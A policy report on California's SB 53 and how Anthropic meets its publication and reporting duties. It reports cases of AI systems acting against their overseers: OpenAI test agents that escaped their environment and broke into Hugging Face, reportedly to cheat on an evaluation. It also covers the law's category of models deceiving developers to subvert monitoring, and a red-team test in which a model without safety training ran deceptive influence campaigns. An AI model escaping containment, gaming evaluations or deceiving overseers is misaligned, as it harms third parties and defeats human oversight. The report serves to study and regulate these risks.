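# Anthropic's Transparency Hub and California's SB 53: what the law requires and what Anthropic has published

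## What does SB 53 require Anthropic to publish, and why did Anthropic endorse it?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude family of language models. It reports on those models, its enforcement and its voluntary commitments in its Transparency Hub, a section of its website. Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required Anthropic to publish some of the safety information it releases. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, issue a report with each new model and notify the state of serious incidents.

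### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after his tougher 2024 bill, SB 1047, failed. *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September 2025, describes the earlier bill's terms. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety protocols before training began, including the ability to shut a model down completely. They would also have had to hire an outside auditor and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. A new state board would have overseen these rules. Penalties would have reached up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for repeat offences.

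Newsom vetoed it. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading, so he commissioned a report from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who has since joined Anthropic.

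The group published its final report in June 2025 and recommended what it called a "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning. AI companies hold most of the relevant expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies gain the power to check their claims. The disclosures are also meant to supply evidence for later policy, because lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early and may act too late if they wait.

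Wiener built these recommendations into SB 53 in July 2025, as Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced. The bill then shrank. By early September, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments meant to meet opponents' concerns had:

- removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
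- raised the revenue line for the fullest duties from $100 million to $500 million;
- taken away the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers;
- moved risk assessments of internally used models out of public view.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also linked the weaker text to lobbying by the technology industry. The changes weakened the "verify" part of "trust but verify" the most.

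### Who is covered, and for which risks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets duties for two tiers of AI developer. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and has the most duties. Anthropic has acted as one. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework, a type of document the law requires only from large frontier developers.

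Nearly all the safety disclosures concern "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

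- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. Many common complaints about AI, such as bias, misinformation or many separate small frauds, therefore fall outside the disclosures that SB 53 requires.

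### The frontier AI framework

The publication duties sit in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The first is that a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, meaning its documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The framework has to appear on the developer's own website. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics:

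1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practices into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them;
3. applying mitigations in light of those tests;
4. reviewing the tests and mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house;
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
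6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs fresh disclosures;
7. securing unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, against theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, the events that developers must report to the state;
9. governing itself internally so that staff carry out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including a model that circumvents oversight.

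The developer must describe its approach to each topic, but the law sets no minimum standard, so the developer chooses its own thresholds and mitigations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage these risks.

SB 53 requires a large developer to "implement" and "comply with" the framework it publishes, so breaking the framework violates state law, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its older voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, carries no such penalty of its own. The requirement also gives developers an awkward incentive to promise little in their frameworks, because that leaves them little to violate.

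The developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, so a developer may weaken its framework as long as it does so publicly and gives a reason. The statute does not define "material modification" or say what counts as publishing "clearly and conspicuously".

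### The transparency report

The second main publication is a transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A developer below the revenue threshold only has to give its website, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output and intended uses, and any general restrictions or conditions on the model's use.

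Large frontier developers must publish all of that, plus summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under their framework, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow the framework for that model. The law does not require them to publish the underlying tests or data. They are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practice in what they disclose.

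SB 53 requires a transparency report when a company deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. Sharing a model mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate it doesn't count. A model used only in-house therefore needs no transparency report, however capable it is. Large developers instead cover in-house use in confidential risk summaries, which they send to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

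Before SB 53 existed, Anthropic was already publishing system cards, which are long documents on a new model's capabilities, safety tests and risks. The law lets a developer put the required information into a longer document such as a system card, so Anthropic does not need to issue a separate transparency report. A system card used this way must still include every required item. The law has no equivalent provision for the frontier AI framework.

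### Redactions, false statements and penalties

Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. For each redaction, they must describe its nature and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

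SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are implementing and complying with their framework. Both bans extend beyond the required documents, so a blog post or an interview could in principle violate them. Statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Legislators added this exemption when they narrowed the bill in September.

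Large frontier developers face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies if they fail to publish or transmit a compliant document, make a prohibited statement, fail to report an incident or violate their own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but the penalty section sets no fine for those that don't. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature had passed by September 2025 carried penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

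### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the last round of amendments. By then the bill had been narrowed and no longer required audits.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 even though it preferred federal rules for frontier AI safety to "a patchwork of state regulations", because it expected that powerful AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington agreed on them (Anthropic, 2025). It preferred SB 53 to the earlier SB 1047 because SB 53 relied on disclosure rather than "prescriptive technical mandates". Federal rules could still replace SB 53, since the act does not apply where federal law preempts it.

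Anthropic's main argument for SB 53 was that, as models grew more powerful, companies could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with rivals. It pointed out that it already published its Responsible Scaling Policy and system cards, and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar practices, but all of this was voluntary. Anthropic argued that a law would remove the incentive to cut back by creating "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional".

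The argument is sound, though limited, and it also serves Anthropic's interests. Anthropic said the bill would formalise what it was already doing, so the added burden would be small for Anthropic and greater for any competitor that disclosed less. The endorsement is therefore weak evidence that SB 53 demanded much of the company.

Anthropic named three respects in which it wanted the law to go further:

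- **Coverage.** The threshold of 10^26 operations was "an acceptable starting point", but it might miss some powerful models.
- **Detail.** Developers should have to disclose more about the tests, evaluations and mitigations they undertake.
- **Adaptability.** Regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changes.

The enacted law only partly meets these requests. On coverage, the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer, but any change requires action by the Legislature. Earlier versions of the bill would have given the Attorney General a limited power of the kind Anthropic wanted, which late amendments removed. On detail, the law requires only summaries and otherwise relies on encouragement. The company's letter to the Legislature, as printed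 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, closely follows Anthropic's public statement but omits the three requests, conceding only that no major piece of legislation is perfect.

Within a year, Anthropic was asking for much more than SB 53 required. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later auditing bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which said it was time "to go beyond transparency". He proposed that qualified third parties test powerful models and that the authorities block or reverse the release of any that fail. Anthropic also supported an Illinois bill that largely copies SB 53 but adds a yearly independent audit, similar to the requirement California had dropped.

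### Other companies and trade groups

Anthropic is the only frontier developer on either the support or the opposition list in the September 2025 committee analysis. It is listed as a supporter, along with the bill's sponsors (Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action) and a coalition of labour unions, AI safety groups and civil society organisations. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta appear on neither list, but Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* reported that OpenAI and Meta lobbied against the bill.

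Most of the public opposition to SB 53 came from trade associations. The Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Consumer Technology Association opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended, and explained why in a joint letter. The committee's staff cautioned that some of these positions may have predated the last amendments, but the joint letter discusses the text of 5 September.

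The associations' best argument against the revenue threshold was that a small company can also build a dangerous model. They cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as proof that small entities can match large ones. The report from the governor's own working group had also advised against thresholds based on the size of the developer. The Legislature partly conceded the point by including a finding in the act that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be needed. Anthropic took the opposite view and praised the bill for sparing startups.

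The associations also objected that a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They wanted the bill to make clear that developers are not responsible for models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified, and to let developers omit confidential material without justifying each redaction. The final act gives developers no time to correct violations and still requires them to justify redactions, but it scales the penalty to the severity of the violation.

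### Changes in 2026

The Legislature does not appear to have amended SB 53 in 2026. An undated copy of the publication section, the California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025), records only the original enactment. The 2026 session did produce separate legislation on auditing. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) highlights SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

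California is considering larger changes. In September 2026, after a series of incidents with rogue AI systems, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years before, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would have the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and allow the state to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. They have no legal force. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI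 Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

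## What has Anthropic published to comply, and where?

Anthropic has responded to SB 53 mainly with its Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) and the system card for each new model. It also publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and regular Risk Reports, which overlap with the required documents but which SB 53 does not require.

### What the FCF contains

Anthropic released the FCF on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail its plans for complying. According to Anthropic's summary, the FCF covered cyber offence, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control over them, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. These risks closely match the harms in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

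The December summary also mentions tiers of model capability, mitigations, protection of model weights and incident response, but doesn't describe any of them. It leaves out internal governance, which the law also requires a framework to address. Anthropic has since described the FCF as documenting its "technical and organizational protocols", so the framework probably covers governance in some form.

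Anthropic gives more detail on the tiers in its system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, sets out these thresholds and threat models from the FCF:

- **Known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1).** The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a weapon with catastrophic potential.
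- **Novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2).** The model can replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind.
- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** People rely heavily on the model, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it can act on its own and hide what it does.
- **Automated AI research.** The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because of automation.
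- **Harmful manipulation.** At Tier 1, the model can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. At Tier 2, it can run deceptive campaigns from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, exploit people's trust and change their beliefs without their noticing.

The RSP shares all of these except harmful manipulation. Most depend on expert judgement rather than a measurable limit, which makes it hard for an outsider to show that Anthropic has misjudged a model. The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares AI companies, similarly found that safety frameworks across the industry had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

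For models it treats as having CB-1 capabilities, Anthropic uses classifiers that screen conversations in real time, controls on who can get exemptions, a bug bounty programme, rapid responses to jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and security against theft of model weights. It applies these safeguards as a precaution, without first proving that a model has crossed the CB-1 threshold.

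### The Hub, the Trust Center and the other documents

A copy of the Transparency Hub that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 lists three parts: a model report, a page on system trust and reporting, and a page on voluntary commitments. The FCF is on the voluntary commitments page, although Anthropic published it to comply with the law. Anthropic last updated that page on 23 July 2026, and it describes the FCF in one paragraph, directly after the RSP.

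The full FCF is in the Trust Center, a portal for security and compliance documents on a subdomain of Anthropic's website. The Hub page links to the portal for "more information on our regulatory compliance", but only at the end of a paragraph on corporate governance. System cards link directly to the FCF. The portal is older than the FCF, and in August 2025 the Hub page already linked to it for the results of outside security assessments.

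Anthropic also publishes separate Risk Reports every three to six months, which it introduced in February 2026 as part of the RSP. A system card covers a newly released model, while a Risk Report assesses the risk from all of Anthropic's models together and explains the company's decisions to continue developing and deploying them. The August 2026 report covers the situation as of 15 July. Anthropic shares the reports with its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, and publishes a redacted version.

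The table below matches the publication duties with these documents.

| What SB 53 requires | Anthropic's document | Location |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier AI framework | FCF | Trust Center, with a summary on the Hub |
| A new version and a justification after a material modification | Current FCF; no justification on the Hub | Trust Center |
| Basic facts about a new or substantially modified model | System card | PDF on Anthropic's website |
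| Summaries of risk assessments, their results, third-party involvement and other steps under the framework | System card, which refers to the latest Risk Report | PDFs on Anthropic's website |

### A system card checked against the law

The September 2026 card shows how Anthropic meets the transparency report requirement. It covers two versions of one model. Fable 5.1 is for general use and blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for vetted users. In the card, Anthropic identifies the FCF as its framework for complying with SB 53, which it refers to by its formal name, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Anthropic does not call the card a transparency report in that passage, but the law does not require the label.

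| Required item | Contents of the card |
|---|---|
| Website | Address on the cover |
| Means of contact | Link to Anthropic's support page |
| Release date | Cover date of 1 September 2026; Anthropic publishes cards alongside releases |
| Languages | A statement that Claude is multilingual and that quality varies by language, plus test results |
| Kinds of output | Text only |
| Intended uses | General use for Fable 5.1; work in sensitive fields by vetted users for Mythos 5.1 |
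| Restrictions | Link to the Usage Policy and an account of the tasks that Fable 5.1 blocks |
| Risk assessments and results | Chapters on chemical and biological weapons, autonomy, cyber, manipulation and alignment |
| Third-party evaluators | Most tests run in-house; several outside testers named |
| Other steps under the framework | Safeguards, and outside testing that informs the launch decision |

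The card addresses every item, though it covers the basic facts briefly and has no separate section on intended uses. Its risk assessments are far more detailed than the summaries SB 53 requires.

On chemical and biological weapons, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. Anthropic designated it CB-1 but judged, with some uncertainty, that it fell short of CB-2. Expert testers found that it rarely produced new ideas, planned too optimistically and made errors that only specialists would catch. No expert rated its help as equal to a world-leading specialist's.

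One exercise gives some reason to doubt that judgement. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialist teams' plans from the generalist teams' plans, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Five teams provide only thin evidence, but the result is directly relevant to the CB-2 threshold, which concerns replacing scarce specialists.

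The manipulation test was less conclusive. Anthropic placed a version of the model without the usual safety training in a simulated social media environment, with account bans and other obstacles, and told it to run two campaigns, one to suppress votes for a candidate and one to inflame social divisions. Its median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 23.5 and 26 for Claude Opus 5, released in July. These scores fell within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2.

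Anthropic nevertheless classed the result as inconclusive. The model had scored close to the maximum, so the test could no longer separate capability levels near the threshold, and the targets were Claude simulations rather than real people. The fully trained model refused the tasks. Anthropic's reasons are fair, but they mean it released the model without an adequate test for one of its own tiers. It says it is developing a better test.

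For automated AI research, Anthropic found that the model was not close to replacing the company's staff and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the company's pace of progress. Findings from METR, an outside group that tests AI models, were consistent with this. Anthropic redacted many of its internal measurements of that pace from the public version of the August Risk Report, so readers have to rely largely on its conclusion.

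Anthropic also raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity tests. Part of the reasoning is in the Risk Report, so readers need both documents to follow it.

The card covers some of the FCF's risks less fully than others. Its contents page lists no section on radiological or nuclear weapons. It has a full chapter on the model's cyber capabilities, which Anthropic describes as the strongest of any model it has released, but the executive summary doesn't give a tier or overall level for cyber risk, although it does for biology.

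Before the September card, Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview also covered tests relating to the RSP and the FCF.

### Has Anthropic revised the FCF?

Anthropic has probably revised the FCF since December 2025, but it has not announced a revision on the Hub. The clearest sign is that Anthropic added "harmful manipulation" to its list of the risks the FCF covers. The sentence listing those risks on the July 2026 Hub page is otherwise almost identical to the one in the December announcement.

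Perhaps the first version already covered manipulation and Anthropic left it out of an announcement about Californian law. Manipulation is largely outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes it among the risks developers should assess. Anthropic also uses the FCF to comply with that code.

The threshold for novel weapons suggests more strongly that Anthropic revised the FCF. Anthropic changed this threshold in the RSP in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern". The September system card gives a single definition of CB-2 for both the RSP and the FCF. Anthropic must have updated the FCF too, unless the FCF already used the newer wording or refers to the RSP.

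Adding a whole category of risk to the FCF looks like a material modification, so SB 53 would require Anthropic to publish a justification even if it made the change for European purposes. The Hub page contains no justification, version number or list of changes for the FCF, though Anthropic may have posted an explanation with the document in the Trust Center.

Anthropic documents the RSP much better. Its RSP page lists each version with the date it took effect, explains what changed and, for most of the recent versions, links to a marked-up copy. The page lists version 3.0 in February 2026 and three updates by the end of May. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed on 8 July.

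### Why the FCF is separate from the RSP

When Anthropic published the FCF, it said the RSP would remain its voluntary policy, describing what it believes best practice should be even where this "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. Keeping the two documents separate also has a legal advantage for Anthropic, because breaking the RSP carries no penalty of its own. Anthropic can set ambitious goals in the RSP, or drop them, without changing what it must do under SB 53.

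Two months later, Anthropic rewrote the RSP. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the language in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) that called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. That language had implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not make a model safe enough.

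*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a blog post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, sets out Anthropic's reasons. A company that stops while its rivals carry on may fall behind less careful developers and lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

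Under version 3.0, Anthropic itself promises to keep its existing protections, but it presents some stronger measures, such as securing model weights against theft by national governments, as recommendations for the whole industry. It also introduced Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding safety goals. In April, it clarified that it could still pause development whenever it saw fit, though it did not commit to doing so.

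The rewrite also narrowed the risks that the RSP covers. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks, and also references to cyber operations, which were under assessment in the old policy but not a formal category. Anthropic did not explain the removals, but Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to see these risks as unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

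The FCF still covers all three, so on these subjects Anthropic's legal framework is now broader than its voluntary policy, which Anthropic had said could go beyond the law. The RSP does go further than SB 53 in other ways. It calls for a public roadmap and public reports on the combined risk from all of Anthropic's models, and the law requires neither.

Williams and Freund's first reaction to the new policy was negative. They thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a clear promise would have drawn scrutiny and possibly regulation. They also thought other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They argued that Anthropic would still mostly be "grading its own homework" and that it could have made more unconditional commitments, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

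They became more positive after studying the policy further. The old commitment was never absolute because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They preferred an honest account of what Anthropic would do to a promise it would not keep. They also valued the Risk Reports for covering some models used only inside the company, and welcomed a new commitment to try to match competitors' better safeguards where the cost was comparable. They thought the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the policy and how its rivals reacted.

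In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic's comparatively detailed framework and its commitments to third-party audits, but recommended that the company reverse part of version 3.0.

In December, Anthropic said that SB 53 ensured safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" as models became more capable or competition grew. Anthropic then dropped its best-known commitment, largely because of competition. It did so openly, publishing a new policy and an explanation, but SB 53 had little to do with that because Anthropic had kept the RSP outside its legal framework. Anthropic repeated this distinction when it announced version 3.0 of the RSP, saying that it met the requirements of California, New York and the EU through public documents including the FCF.

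## What must Anthropic report to the state, and how much of it can the public see?

SB 53 also requires Anthropic to send Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's own use of its models. Anthropic does not have to publish either, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

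The California Legislature defined four kinds of critical safety incident. Only one of them can occur before anyone has come to harm.

| Incident | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or theft of them | Death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | On the most natural reading, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
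| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the model's conduct must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" and occur outside a test designed to elicit it |

These thresholds are high. If thieves copied the weights of Anthropic's most capable model and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not be a critical safety incident. The threshold is lower for a model that deceives its developer, but Anthropic would have to judge whether the behaviour was deceptive and whether it showed a material increase in risk. Anthropic would also usually be the only party with the evidence.

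### Deadlines and confidentiality

Anthropic must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, Anthropic must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which could be a police force rather than Cal OES. It probably must also report the incident to Cal OES, because the 15-day rule covers "any" critical safety incident.

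An incident report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The statute does not require the report to include a cause or a plan to prevent a repeat. Anthropic may amend the report later.

Members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where they and developers can file reports confidentially. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

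Incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act. The Legislature reasoned that releasing their contents could endanger the public or hinder the response to an incident. Cal OES and the Attorney General may share the reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. SB 53 does not require anyone to tell the public or the victims about an incident. CalMatters (2025) reported that the law's transparency measures "stop short of full public visibility". But the act does not prevent Anthropic from publishing its own reports.

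California may not always receive the reports. Cal OES can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict, even if it doesn't require them to report to California. A developer that chooses this route must notify Cal OES, and breaking the federal rule then also violates SB 53.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

Developers don't have to publish a transparency report for models they use only in-house. Large frontier developers must instead send Cal OES a confidential summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set and communicate in writing.

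The Legislature left the contents of these summaries almost entirely to developers. It listed what an incident report must contain but did not do so for a summary, and it required summaries only of assessments that a developer has carried out. A developer could not easily avoid doing assessments, though, because it must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses this risk.

The summaries are more secret than the incident reports. Cal OES must let only staff with a specific need to know see them. The provision that lets the state share incident reports with lawmakers and other agencies does not mention the summaries, and neither does the requirement for annual public statistics. Anthropic's voluntary Risk Reports are a partial substitute for readers.

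### Whistleblowers

Anthropic's staff are another possible source of information for the state. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not silence or punish them for disclosing information if they have reasonable cause to believe it shows one of two things:

- a catastrophic risk from the developer's activities puts the public's health or safety in specific and substantial danger;
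- the developer has violated SB 53.

Covered employees can take this information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. They can also use an existing state whistleblower hotline. The list does not include Cal OES or journalists.

The law also helps employees who sue over retaliation. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. Courts can order a developer to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can award attorney's fees to an employee who wins.

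Large developers must also give covered employees an internal channel for raising these concerns anonymously. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors quarterly. It does not have to share them with an officer or director the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic describes three main channels for staff: an emergency alert system for potentially harmful uses of its services, a general forum where they can propose ways to make its work safer, and an anonymous channel reserved for reports that Anthropic may have broken its safety commitments under the RSP. Anthropic promises confidentiality and no retaliation. It describes the channels as open to employees in general, which goes further than the law requires.

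The anonymous channel the Hub describes is still too narrow for SB 53. The law requires an anonymous way to report both violations of the act, including breaches of the FCF, and catastrophic dangers, even if they break no commitment. An employee who believed that Anthropic had ignored its FCF procedures for nuclear risks, which the RSP no longer covers, could not learn from the Hub's description where to report it anonymously. The description also omits the monthly updates and the quarterly reports to directors. Anthropic may have explained all this to staff privately, since the law requires it to notify covered employees of their rights but not to publish the details.

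Critics think the law protects too few whistleblowers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The final definition does not cover an engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for incident risk. As the statute is worded, it does not cover outside contractors either.

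California's general whistleblower law partly fills this gap by protecting other employees who report violations of the law, including SB 53. It is less useful to someone who sees a serious danger but no violation, which could easily happen because SB 53 sets no minimum standard of safety.

The whistleblower provisions also count property damage from stolen model weights as a critical safety incident, and the models involved need not meet the computing threshold for a frontier model. The protections therefore cover employees who manage those risks, even though the company would not have to report such an incident to Cal OES.

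### The OpenAI and Hugging Face case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. They were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that hundreds of agents took part and that the attack lasted about two and a half days.

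The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported. The definitions largely explain why:

- **Weights.** This category requires death or bodily injury, and none of these accounts mentions any. They describe an attack on another company's systems, not the theft of OpenAI's weights.
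- **Catastrophic risk.** A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is one of the kinds of conduct that the law treats as potentially catastrophic. The harm, however, appears to have been far below 50 casualties or $1 billion.
- **Loss of control.** This describes the event best, but it too requires death or bodily injury.
- **Deception.** No injury is necessary, so this is the only category that might have applied.

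There is a reasonable case for calling it deception. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, and a coordinated attack on another company suggests a higher risk of something worse. The evaluation was apparently not designed to make them deceive OpenAI, so the exception for such tests may not apply. But exploiting a flaw in a test environment is not necessarily a "deceptive technique" against the developer, and the law also requires a material increase in catastrophic risk. The state's conclusion is defensible, but less obvious for deception than for the other three categories.

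The case also shows a weakness in the 15-day deadline, which begins only when the developer discovers the incident. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. A developer that monitors its models poorly may therefore get more time to report, and it cannot report an incident it never notices.

Senator Scott Wiener responded that Governor Newsom should have gone with the original draft, SB 1047. That bill would have applied at an earlier stage than most of SB 53, but no one can know whether its safety protocols would have contained OpenAI's agents.

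OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California on 21 August to strengthen it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, described OpenAI as the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, including conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

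OpenAI's definition does not depend on injury, so it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. The request may also have served OpenAI's commercial interests. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, said large companies could absorb the cost of such safeguards more easily than their competitors. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI made the proposal only ten days before the legislative session ended, and the Legislature does not appear to have adopted it.

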